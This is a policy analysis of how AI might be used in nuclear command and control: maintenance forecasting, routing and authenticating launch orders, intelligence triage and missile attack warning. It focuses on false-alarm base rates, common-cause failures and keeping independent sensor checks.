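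Image-recognition software could help technicians search X-rays of ageing components for cracks. In design work, engineers can train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation. They run the full simulation a few thousand times and train the model on the results. The model then gives approximate answers in a fraction of a second, so designers can try a million variations and put only the most promising through the full simulation. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories are also adopting general-purpose AI. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three.

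Experts have months or years to review this work, as they do with the chip design that Scharre accepted in the CSIS debate. McDonnell and colleagues list nuclear weapon surety, which covers protection against accidents and unauthorised use, among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk. But a model trained on simulations inherits their errors, and checking its answer against the same simulation will not reveal them. The risk grows as a design moves further from those the country exploded in tests before 1992. A mistake about how a material ages could also affect every warhead of one type, and a bomber or submarine crew would have no way to discover it.

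### When one error reaches the whole force

Using a single AI model to assess a whole missile force creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats safeguards meant to fail independently. The usual case for AI in maintenance assumes instead that a mistake affects one part on one aircraft. Suppose that human inspectors, working separately, wrongly pass one missile in every hundred. In a force of 400, about four unfit missiles would count as ready, and almost never more than a dozen. If one model assessed all 400, with a 1 percent chance of a flaw that made it overlook the same decaying component in every missile, the average would still be four. However, there would be a 99 percent chance that no unfit missiles counted as ready and a 1 percent chance that 400 did.

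Mechanics could inexpensively guard against defects the model misses by choosing 20 missiles at random and inspecting them by hand. They would almost certainly find a defect present in all 400, provided they knew how to look for it. Submarines and bombers also give the United States some protection, as long as the same model doesn't assess them too.

The opposite error, a false warning, would ground working weapons. In peacetime, a false warning about a part used in every bomber would lead to a few weeks of inspections. In a crisis, the commander would have to choose between taking the bombers off alert and overruling the safety system. An adversary with access to the maintenance data might try to force that choice, without needing access to the weapons or the launch codes.

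Software that saves maintenance hours could also weaken the safeguard of human inspection. Military rules tie the number of maintenance staff to the hours of work, so saving hours can lead to cuts in the workforce that inspects the parts. The Army exempted one truck unit from such cuts after it saved 6,100 hours in a year, and the Navy was drafting a similar policy for aircraft, but officials told GAO that these were not permanent solutions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop raised the related worry that people lose skills as they come to rely on machines.

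The other hard case concerns the readiness figures that leaders see. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, asking how he could become efficient at "understanding what's the status of my forces". Cotton said AI and machine learning could save a lot of time there. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, has had an "alert availability" model since 2021. Officials use it to balance the arrival of the new Sentinel missiles against the number of missiles that must stay on alert. Nothing public indicates that the model uses AI.

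A commander needs to know whether a readiness figure is a count or a forecast. "Ten bombers are ready" may mean that mechanics inspected ten bombers this morning, or that a model predicts ten will work. In peacetime the difference matters little, because someone can telephone the base. In a crisis, a president might read a falling forecast as a sign that the force is deteriorating and that waiting is dangerous. An inflated forecast might make him too confident that he could retaliate later. Software that was harmless while it scheduled repairs then affects a decision about nuclear use, and its figures also feed the planners' strike calculations. Showing the time of the last physical inspection beside each figure would remove some of the ambiguity.

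### How a launch order travels

Once a president has chosen an option, the order has to reach crews who may be underground, in the air or at sea. It is sent as an emergency action message. The exact format is secret, but former launch officers have described the general contents. The message is about as long as a social media post and identifies the chosen war plan, the time to launch, the codes that unlock the weapons, and a code that proves the order is genuine. Radio hobbyists can hear such messages on shortwave as strings of letters and digits, but they can't decode them.

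The message can travel through cables, satellites, shortwave radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. Minuteman crews also have hardened cables between their control centres and the silos. Crew members copy the message and check that its format is valid before they turn to their sealed codes. Comparing the codes needs no judgement about who might have sent the message or why. The order is valid if the codes match; otherwise, the crew must not act on it.

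A match shows that the sender had the right codes, not that the president was well informed or that the order was wise. The check is hard to fake. If the code had six characters, each a random letter or digit, a forger with one guess would have about a 1 in 2.2 billion chance of matching it. A cloned voice or a convincing message written by AI would not improve those odds.

### Choosing a path under jamming

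Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command told a conference in March 2025 that AI should determine "the fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision-maker to "the shooter". In remarks quoted by Trevithick, he explained that signals would be going in many directions, some channels might be compromised, and a human operator would not be able to tell which were safe. McDonnell and colleagues also expect the United States to seek faster transmission of presidential orders, since this would give leaders more time to decide. There is no public figure for how much time it could save.

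A routing program could measure the strength and delay of every link, detect a degrading satellite channel, and move traffic to another frequency or relay before the channel failed. Whether this makes delivery more likely depends on what the program replaces. If a headquarters sends a message over four independent routes, each with a 70 percent chance of delivering it, the chance that at least one copy arrives is about 99.2 percent. A program that picked a single route with a 90 percent chance of success would do much worse. Such a program should therefore help the headquarters send more copies over better links rather than pick a single route.

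Shared software can also make all the routes fail together. If one program controls the four routes and has a 2 percent chance of failing completely, the risk that no copy arrives rises from 0.8 percent to about 2.8 percent. Even if the program raised each route's chance of delivering the message from 70 to 85 percent, that risk would still be about 2 percent. The remedy is to keep some routes out of the program's control, or to have the equipment return to the old fixed broadcast when the program fails.

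A routing error can threaten the "never" half of the always/never requirement if it loses an order to cancel an attack. This is an exception to the previous section's claim that routing errors threaten only the "always" half. A bomber with a valid attack order may still be hours from its target when the president changes his mind, and if the routing program loses the cancellation, the crew could use a weapon against his wishes. The exception doesn't apply to missiles, because nobody can recall them after launch. Routing software for nuclear forces should therefore protect a cancellation at least as well as a launch order.

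### Judging whether an order is genuine

The Federation of American Scientists workshop listed "identity & signal verification" among the things AI could do in communications. One version would analyze the radio signal itself. Transmitters of the same model differ slightly in how they start up and hold a frequency, and a trained AI system can learn those differences. It might then flag a message that appears to come from an American relay aircraft but was sent by another transmitter. Another version would look for unusual timing, an unexpected route or odd formatting.

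These methods could expose an impostor who had stolen valid codes, which the existing check cannot do. But a trained model produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for crews to accept a message. Raising that threshold lets fewer forged messages through, any of which could violate the "never" half of the requirement by starting a launch that no president ordered. It also makes crews reject more genuine orders, which violates the "always" half because they might fail to retaliate. No threshold avoids both risks. The danger depends on how the system combines the model's score with the code check.

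| Arrangement | A forged order | A genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Both the code check and the AI must accept it | Less likely to pass | More likely to fail |
| Acceptance by either is enough | More likely to pass | Less likely to fail |
| The code check decides and the AI may add a warning | Crew may refuse it despite matching codes | Crew may hesitate or refuse |

Requiring an order to pass both the code check and an AI check would make crews reject more genuine orders. If garbling makes the code check reject one genuine order in a thousand, and the AI wrongly rejects two in a hundred, crews would reject about 2.1 percent of genuine orders, roughly 21 times as many as with the code check alone. The rate would probably be higher in war, because damaged transmitters, backup aircraft and improvised routes would make genuine orders look unlike the peacetime messages in the training data. An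 adversary could also try to make genuine traffic look suspicious, which may be easier than forging an order.

Accepting an order that passes either check would be reckless, because an order could then be accepted without a valid code. If the crew received an advisory warning instead, they would have only minutes to decide whether to trust a matching code or the warning. It would be safer to send such warnings to communications specialists, who can investigate the transmitter, and let the codes alone determine whether the crew treats the order as valid.

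Repairing a damaged message raises a similar problem. Engineers already use error-correcting codes, which add extra characters so that a receiver can restore lost ones by fixed rules. A generative model would instead fill the gap with the most likely text. Authenticating the complete message afterwards would usually catch a wrong guess, but if the authentication covered only part of the message, the crew might accept a plausible but wrong target plan or launch time. This risk is one reason to share workshop participants' greater concern about communications when generative AI is involved.

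Routing and authentication are easy to separate in theory. A program that only sends copies of a message along different paths doesn't need the authentication codes or the power to discard a message. The program Neuman proposes would also decide which channels were compromised. When sending, it would avoid those channels, but when receiving, it could block whatever arrives on them, and it would then be deciding which orders a crew sees. To keep the tasks separate, engineers would have to prevent the routing program from deleting, altering or approving orders.

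US officers have not publicly asked for AI to authenticate launch orders. Neuman told the conference that a human had to remain in the loop because the output is only as good as the data, and that the person's job was to make sure the transmitted data were "exactly right". On the same panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. That promise does not cover what software may do to the order afterwards. However, a US statute lists validating command communications among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

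### Defending the networks

Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same audience that AI could use historical data to predict maintenance needs and plan upgrades for command systems. She also said that trends in cybersecurity data could be useful to decision-makers. Trevithick takes this as a sign that AI could help defend nuclear networks against hacking and radio interference.

Defensive software of this kind usually learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it. It might detect that a maintenance computer had begun contacting a message server at night, or that an account was copying far more files than usual. Analysts cannot read every connection, so the software could help them. But with so much traffic, even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. If a network has a million connections a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts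 get a thousand false alarms a day and may have to find a single intruder among them.

A nuclear crisis would make the task harder, because commanders would raise alert levels, disperse aircraft and move to backup headquarters, and network traffic would change suddenly in ways that resemble an attack. If software mistook this traffic for an attack and could only alert an analyst, the error would waste some of the analyst's time, but if it could isolate suspicious computers, it might cut off a command post that was about to pass on an order. A loss of signal is also ambiguous, because it could come from jamming, a solar storm, a broken amplifier or the start of an attack. A program that labels it "jamming" is already giving commanders an assessment of what an adversary is doing.

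The training data may also include an intruder's activity, which the software could then treat as normal. Wehsener and colleagues advise operators to assume that an intruder is already inside. Engineers can reduce the risk by testing the software with staged intrusions and keeping older detection rules running alongside it. They can also let it isolate office and maintenance computers by itself but require a person's approval before it disconnects anything that carries orders. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected attackers to have AI too, so relying on human defenders alone is also risky.

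## Intelligence collection and triage

Analysts who watch foreign nuclear forces, like the people defending NC3 networks, receive far more data than they can examine. Intelligence triage sorts collected material so that analysts first see what a system ranks as most important. It supports situation monitoring, though in the United States much of the work happens in intelligence agencies outside NC3. Most of the public evidence comes from one of them, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images. Its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in April that the volume of data reaching the agency would more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

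### How software sorts the material

Before an analyst opens a satellite photograph of a missile base, software can line it up with earlier ones and mark what has changed. A trained model can then compare the shapes with labelled examples of launchers, cranes and lorries, and score each possible match. Pictures with high scores go to the top of the queue. Software can also group intercepted signals by frequency and pattern, estimate where each transmitter is, and move those resembling transmissions from a known command post up the queue. Language models can translate written reports, group those that describe the same event, and rank them by relevance to an analyst's question. In each case, someone decides how far down the list people will read.

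The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sorts imagery with Maven, which grew out of a Pentagon project launched in 2017 to find targets in drone video. Brett Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, testified in March that Maven had more than 30,000 active users. Military commands had told the agency that Maven cut the time to detect an object by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Other automated tools, which spot changes and patterns, did about 30 percent of basic analytic work. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, computer vision had earlier helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. These figures come from the agency and its users, and they measure speed and volume, not how many objects the software overlooked.

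### Weeks of notice and minutes of notice

The terms for warning are confusing. In older military usage, "strategic warning" comes before an attack begins and "tactical warning" after it. But Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, use "strategic warning" for the sensor network that detects missiles in flight. They say it might also pick up "unusual activity in an adversary's military posture", which is a different job from detecting missiles.

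Missile warning establishes whether a physical event has happened. A rocket is hot and follows a predictable path, so crews can check infrared satellite and radar data against each other. They also have written procedures and measures of effectiveness, which *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises. In intelligence warning, analysts use circumstantial evidence to try to work out what a government is preparing to do. A launcher that leaves its garrison may be going to an exercise, a repair depot or a firing position. Analysts usually have hours or weeks to determine which, although NGA's watch centre can pass on a spoken notice within seconds or minutes.

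The extra time is a large part of why triage looks safer than missile warning. It helps only with material that somebody opens.

### The pictures nobody opens

Triage software can rank an unimportant picture too high or an important one too low. An analyst who opens the unimportant picture sees, for example, that the reported launcher is a timber lorry, and rejects it. Nobody opens an important picture that is ranked too low, so analysts cannot correct that mistake by carefully reviewing the pictures the software ranks highly.

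Suppose satellites collect 10,000 pictures of a rival's missile regions in a day, and 100 of them show a launcher outside its base. Analysts have time to examine 500. The invented figures below compare a day when the software performs as it did in testing with a day after the rival has changed its camouflage.

| | As tested | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures collected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
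| Pictures showing a launcher | 100 | 100 |
| Pictures reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms among those reviewed | 410 | 460 |
| Launcher pictures found | 90 | 40 |
| Launcher pictures missed | 10 | 60 |

On the first day the software is clearly useful. Analysts who picked 500 pictures at random would expect to find five launchers, and even experts who knew where to look would struggle to find 90. On the second day the analysts correctly reject 460 false alarms but still miss most of the launchers. They may also wrongly conclude that the rival has calmed down, because if they believe the software finds nine launchers in ten, 40 sightings suggest only about 44 pictures with launchers in them.

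Analysts can look for missed pictures by opening a random sample of the low-ranked ones, but this leaves less time for the rest of the queue. A sample of 200 would have about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of the 60 pictures missed on the second day, but only a 19 percent chance of including any of the ten missed on the first day. The chance of including one particular picture would be 2 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal that the software has broken down, but it rarely recovers a single crucial picture. Engineers can also plant pictures with known answers in the queue, but this measures the miss rate only for the kinds of object they thought to plant.

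None of this is unique to AI, since analysts without it leave even more unread. But relying on one model brings the same risk of common-cause failure as in maintenance. If the model overlooks a launcher because of a new kind of netting, it will probably miss the launcher every time. Adding a second model may not help much. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reviews experiments in which slight changes to an image misled several independently built models, and the attackers didn't need to know how the models worked.

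The same article describes an experimental Air Force target-recognition program that engineers had trained on a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it with several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. This is only one program, and the published figures don't separate false alarms from misses, but the result shows why a model's own confidence is a poor guide to where in the queue analysts can safely stop reviewing.

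False alarms are easier to correct only while the analyst can see the evidence. McDonnell and colleagues imagine software that gives too much weight to routine movements of nuclear forces and feeds its result into a second program that compiles warnings for leaders. Someone reading that warning would have no image to check. NGA has taken a step against this by labelling products that no person has touched as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), as Freedberg (2025) reported. The label helps whoever receives such a product, but it does not help when an analyst misses a conclusion because the relevant image stayed at the bottom of the list.

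### When the software works

Software that could find mobile missiles and submarines would threaten a rival's second-strike force even if it never made a mistake. Shanahan calls continuous AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Yet in the same article he lists more consistent tracking of an adversary's systems among the effects that experts think could be stabilising. Tracking could have either effect, depending on how complete and up to date it is.

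Physics still limits intelligence collection. Fetter and Sankaran point out that ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide about 30 percent of the time over land. Using weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year. Radar works at night and through cloud, and small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, so a constellation of hundreds or thousands could watch the ground persistently. Software would then have to distinguish missile launchers from other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked from outside like a common articulated lorry, and there were hundreds of thousands of those on Soviet roads. Submarines are even harder to find. One moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes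 no surface waves that a radar satellite could detect.

A disarming strike also requires far more accuracy than triage does. If a rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating them all is about 1 in 38,000. To have an even chance of locating them all, the attacker would need about a 99.3 percent chance of locating each one. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that the attacker must also destroy the rival's submarines within minutes and prevent the rival from launching on warning.

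However, a government can lose confidence in its forces well before that point. In 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of the force. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Iran's first two waves of retaliation had included 150 missiles, and later waves only tens. This shows that partial success against launchers can blunt a response, but it is not evidence about AI, because the paper credits years of preparation, infiltration of the Iranian military and smuggled drones. *Is the Hunt Back On?* also models an American strike on China's mobile missiles in the 2030s and estimates that, even with the force on high alert, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive. It concludes that attempting such a strike would still be dangerous and very difficult, though this might reassure Chinese planners less than American ones.

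AI tracking would matter most in a crisis, once mobile launchers disperse. pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker already knows to look. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even without continuous tracking, a state that can see the preparations for dispersal may be tempted to attack before the launchers leave. The rival then has an incentive either to disperse sooner or to build more weapons so that enough survive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) expected the second incentive to cause arms races.

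### Disabling missiles before they fire

"Left of launch" is a military term for acting against a missile before it fires, to the left of the launch on a timeline. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. None of these requires AI, but software that could recognise launch preparations early would make all of them more practical.

US officials have been interested in stopping missiles before launch, or "left of launch", for more than a decade. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes a 2014 memo in which the heads of the US Army and Navy recommended left-of-launch methods as part of a more sustainable and cost-effective missile defence. A 2019 government review combined attacks on missiles before launch with interceptors and protective measures such as dispersal. Pentagon slides on Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, call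 for a system "integrated left-right of launch". Defense One (2025) explains that this includes intelligence work long before a launch. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 Reuters report of research into using machine learning to anticipate missile launches by North Korea and others, and to track and target the missiles.

Claims about what AI now does in such operations rest on weaker evidence. The New Republic argues that the AI-assisted intelligence the United States used against Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal. It cites Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for a strategic decision-making platform and reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. The contract shows that the Air Force is buying prediction software, but not that anyone has used the software to choose a missile for sabotage or attack. A speaker quoted in Space4Peace's *Countering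 missile threats ‘left of launch’* said that quickly processing data on missile threats with AI, including language models, would be critical, but the speaker was describing what is needed, not what AI does now.

Supporters consider left of launch defensive because a missile disabled on the ground needs no interceptor. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists responded to the 2019 review by arguing that adding attack operations amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American claim that it was defensive. Her objection is hard to answer when the target is a large nuclear power. An attack might remove the threat from a few North Korean missiles, but an attack on Russia would leave hundreds of weapons with a government that had just been attacked.

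False alarms also have a different consequence here, because a preemptive attack has to come before any launch that would confirm the prediction. If a rival prepares to fire on one day in 10,000, and a model catches 99 percent of real preparations but raises an alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days, only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The New Republic reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions Rhombus's software made in 2023 were accurate, or 78 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well software predicts rare events, because someone who had predicted "no nuclear attack today" every day since 1946 would have a perfect record but be useless for warning of an attack.

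### What earlier knowledge can prevent

Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection. The best argument for this is that AI could alert leaders days before a crisis. The US military has run experiments in which software searches many indicators for signs such as troops gathering near a border. A president who learns of a build-up a week early can telephone the other leader, consult allies or move vulnerable forces out of reach, and has time to check whether the report is wrong.

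Better monitoring could also support arms control. Fetter and Sankaran expect that closer observation of weapons development, deployed forces and treaty compliance would make surprises less likely and discourage governments from planning for the worst. McDonnell and colleagues cite a more cautious study by Jane Vaynman, who thought that AI could improve monitoring but that people may have overstated the benefit, given how unreliable AI is.

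Sometimes the most useful intelligence finding is that an expected buildup has not happened. Five years ago STRATCOM predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found from commercial satellite images and other open sources that the increase had not happened so far, and that work on new missiles and bombers was well behind schedule. The article does not attribute this finding to AI, but software could help analysts make such checks more often. Rhombus officials claim that the company helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others might have mistaken for nuclear escalation, though this is the company's own account.

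An analyst who reports that a rival has not dispersed its launchers is relying on software to detect any that moved, so the software's miss rate matters a great deal. If misses are random, a model that catches nine launchers in ten would almost never overlook 20 at once. But cloud, new camouflage or a change in radio practice could hide all 20. Evidence that an adversary is not preparing to attack is therefore strongest when it comes from several kinds of source, and when it concerns things that are hard to hide, such as silo construction.

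### One label for several uses

"Intelligence triage" properly means only deciding the order in which an analyst reads material. In debates about AI and nuclear weapons, the term often covers several uses that need different information and carry different dangers.

| Use | How fresh the information must be | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking material for analysts | Depends on the question | Important items ranked too low |
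| Counting silos and bases for arms control | Weeks old is often enough | Hidden or disguised weapons |
| Watching for preparations in a crisis | Hours old | An exercise that looks like an attack, or a temptation to strike first |
| Tracking mobile missiles and submarines | Minutes old, and continuous | Success that threatens a second-strike force |
| Selecting missiles to disable before launch | Minutes old | Attacking a rival that was not about to fire |

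A government could reasonably accept the first two and refuse the last two, but separating them is difficult because the tasks can share software and data. Markham testified that NGA was working with the agency that runs American spy satellites to use Maven's tools for automatic target recognition as well as collection. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that Maven had substantially shortened targeting work in exercises.

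Delaying the data is one practical way to separate arms control monitoring from targeting. An hour after a satellite detects it, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. A day-old sighting is still good enough for counting launchers but nearly useless for hitting one on the move. An agency could therefore give its arms control analysts the older data and restrict who receives live positions. That would limit what its own staff could do with the information, but a rival could not confirm that the live positions were being kept from strike planners.

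## Attack warning and assessment

Officers watching for a missile attack have about half an hour between launch and impact, and a president who wants to retaliate before the warheads land may have only seven minutes of that time to decide. Supporters of using AI in attack warning expect it to prevent false alarms and give the president more time to decide. But the warning process already has a strong safeguard against false alarms because it uses two kinds of sensor, and some uses of AI would weaken that safeguard.

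### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to missiles launched from Russia. The timeline is an informed reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, not an official document. The right-hand column below adds the points where AI could enter the warning process.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
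|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust and alerts the warning centres | Filtering out other heat sources, classifying the launch |
| By 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Stating confidence |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect his advisers | Summarising the evidence |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs him on the threat and the options, and recommends one | |
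| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and teams confirm the attack | Fusing radar and satellite data |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | |
| 17–20 | He chooses an option, and the Pentagon sends the order | |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

In Blair's timeline, the president joins the call, and may hear a recommendation, before any radar has detected a missile. Saltini and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The historical record fits Blair's version better, since a single radar set off a high-level conference in October 1979. The two-sensor rule probably applies to deciding whether an attack is real, not to making the first telephone calls.

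People assess warning reports at several levels. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three kinds of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts evaluated what the sensors had detected. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, another 3,703 about routine matters, and four threat assessment conferences. They had never held a missile attack conference.

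The senators also wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who manage the response. Blair reports that STRATCOM, which prepares the response, has since become more central to assessing attacks and notifying the president. Software that both assessed an attack and proposed a response would merge the two roles further.

### Why the sensors must differ

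The satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, which burns for four to seven minutes. The radar detects radio waves reflected from a solid object, whether or not its motor is burning. The military calls using both "dual phenomenology", and it is useful because the two sensors make different mistakes. Solar glare can look like a missile to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't give a radar a solid object to track. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* documents an October 1979 incident in which a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an old rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The rocket body was about to fall out of orbit and had no burning motor, so an infrared satellite would have detected no matching launch.

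A second satellite helps to fix a missile's position, but it is a weaker check than a radar because a fire that looks like a launch on one infrared sensor may well look like one on another.

The protection has gaps. Under the 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses, a type of sensor counted as "green", the best rating, once it covered 75 percent of the area a threat might come from. Some missiles could therefore have come from places that only one type covered. Cruise missiles are a bigger problem, because they fly low and give off little heat. Blair expects that stealthy ones fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

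### What AI could improve

Under the 2011 instruction, operators could adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero. Lowering a brightness threshold, for example, catches fainter missiles but also more fires. The best technical argument for machine learning in warning is that it could reduce both missed missiles and false alarms. A learned filter could do this if it used changes in brightness, the source's movement and the weather to distinguish missiles from fires better than brightness alone does.

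Classification is the next step. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones. Computers were already matching satellite data against known Soviet missiles in 1980. Agahi adds that software could look for unusual sensor readings and warn operators that the equipment, rather than an enemy, was producing an alarm.

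Earlier detection of faint missiles would also have a deterrent effect. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that a first strike is more likely to succeed if it goes undetected, so a system that misses fewer attacks gives a rival less reason to try one. Shanahan notes that many experts who fear AI in nuclear command still think better early warning could be stabilising. Software also does not get tired during night shifts, as human operators do.

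Attack warning may already use some machine learning. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new processing software for a missile-warning squadron in Colorado. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, quotes an executive of the developer, SciTec, as saying the software had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and was dramatically more sensitive. In 2011 the same squadron was one of several operating the infrared satellites used for both battlefield and nuclear warning. If the executive's claim is right, machine learning is closer to nuclear warning than Shanahan's September 2025 article suggested. But the executive gave no false-alarm rate, which greater sensitivity usually raises. In China, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, the systems that use AI for decision-making and situational awareness include radars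 and early-warning platforms.

Combining data from different sensors is more contentious. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice calls for alerts with confidence scores, for use by analysts or in automated workflows. Pooling the data can reveal a missile that no single sensor would have reported, but it can also hide disagreement between sensors.

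Suppose that software scores each object from 0 to 1 on each sensor, and a sensor reports a missile at 0.8 or above. Under a rule that requires both sensors to report a missile, a satellite score of 0.95 and a radar score of 0.4 would not confirm an attack, because the radar score is too low. A fusion program that averages the scores and raises an alarm at 0.65 would report an attack, because the average is 0.675. It would also catch a real but faint missile that scored 0.7 on both sensors, which the two-sensor rule would miss. Real fusion programs are more sophisticated than an average, but one strong false signal can still outweigh a low score from another sensor.

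*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) suggests that China may be giving up confirmation by separate sensors in this way. Researchers linked to China's military have published several designs for fused missile detection, and some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. The evidence comes mostly from technical journals, and Richter and Tom concede that they cannot judge China's actual rules with high confidence. They write that running a separate algorithm for each type of sensor, and treating the fused result as advice, could preserve the safeguard. The American notice requires part of this, since the software must record where its data came from.

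### How much one alarm proves

Even a very accurate sensor can be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, because real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one event in 100 million is a real attack, where an "event" is anything the sensor picks up and the software has to judge. Suppose also that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and misreads one harmless event in a million as an attack. The table shows the expected results for 100 million events.

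| | One sensor | Two independent sensors, both required |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Real attacks reported | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | About 1% | About 99.99% |
| Chance of missing a real attack | 1% | About 2% |

With one sensor, there are about a hundred false alarms for every real one. If a second sensor must confirm the alarm, a false alarm gets through only when that sensor misreads the same harmless event, which it does once in a million times. Requiring both sensors to agree somewhat raises the chance of missing an attack. The calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently, which would no longer be true if both relied on the same model.

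AI that made one sensor ten times less likely to misread a harmless event would cut the false alarms from 100 to 10. That would save duty officers much work, but an alarm from that sensor would still be genuine only about 9 percent of the time. The second sensor raises that percentage far more, so a government that used AI to improve each sensor but let their errors become linked could easily end up worse off.

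The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis made an attack a thousand times more likely, so that one event in 100,000 was real, the same alarm from the same single sensor would be right about 91 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Any program that displays "probability of attack" must therefore contain an assumption about politics, whether or not its designers chose one deliberately.

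Older warning systems have reported attacks with high confidence and been wrong. *Man and Machine* (2013) describes an American radar alarm in October 1960 at a level that meant a 99.9 percent likelihood of attack. Officers doubted it partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in 1983, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said that it had given the warning its "highest" confidence. It would be safer for software to report only how strongly the sensor data favour a missile over a harmless cause. People could then combine that with what they know about the other government's situation. Agahi similarly distinguishes between detecting a launch, which AI may do well, and deciding whether the launch is a threat.

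### No real attack to test against

Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate in the table but not the missed-attack rate. Harmless events are plentiful, and if software processed three million of them without a false alarm, engineers could be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate was below one in a million. To show with the same confidence that it detects at least 99 percent of attacks, the software would have to face 299 real attacks without missing one.

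Missile tests provide useful training data because test missiles produce real exhaust and follow real flight paths. But most tests involve one missile or a few, often launched from a known range. An actual attack might involve hundreds launched from operational silos and submarines, after the attacker had jammed or damaged some of the warning satellites. Wehsener and colleagues point out that analysts and policymakers often see only an AI system's output, so they may not know when conditions no longer match the training data.

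Simulation can fill some of the gap in training data, but the software then learns to recognize attacks as they appear in the simulator. In November 1979 someone accidentally fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers, and the displays showed a mass Soviet raid. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and leaders took six minutes to see that satellite data did not confirm any missiles. A model trained on simulated attacks might well have been more confident than the officers that the raid was real, since the false data would have looked just like its training examples.

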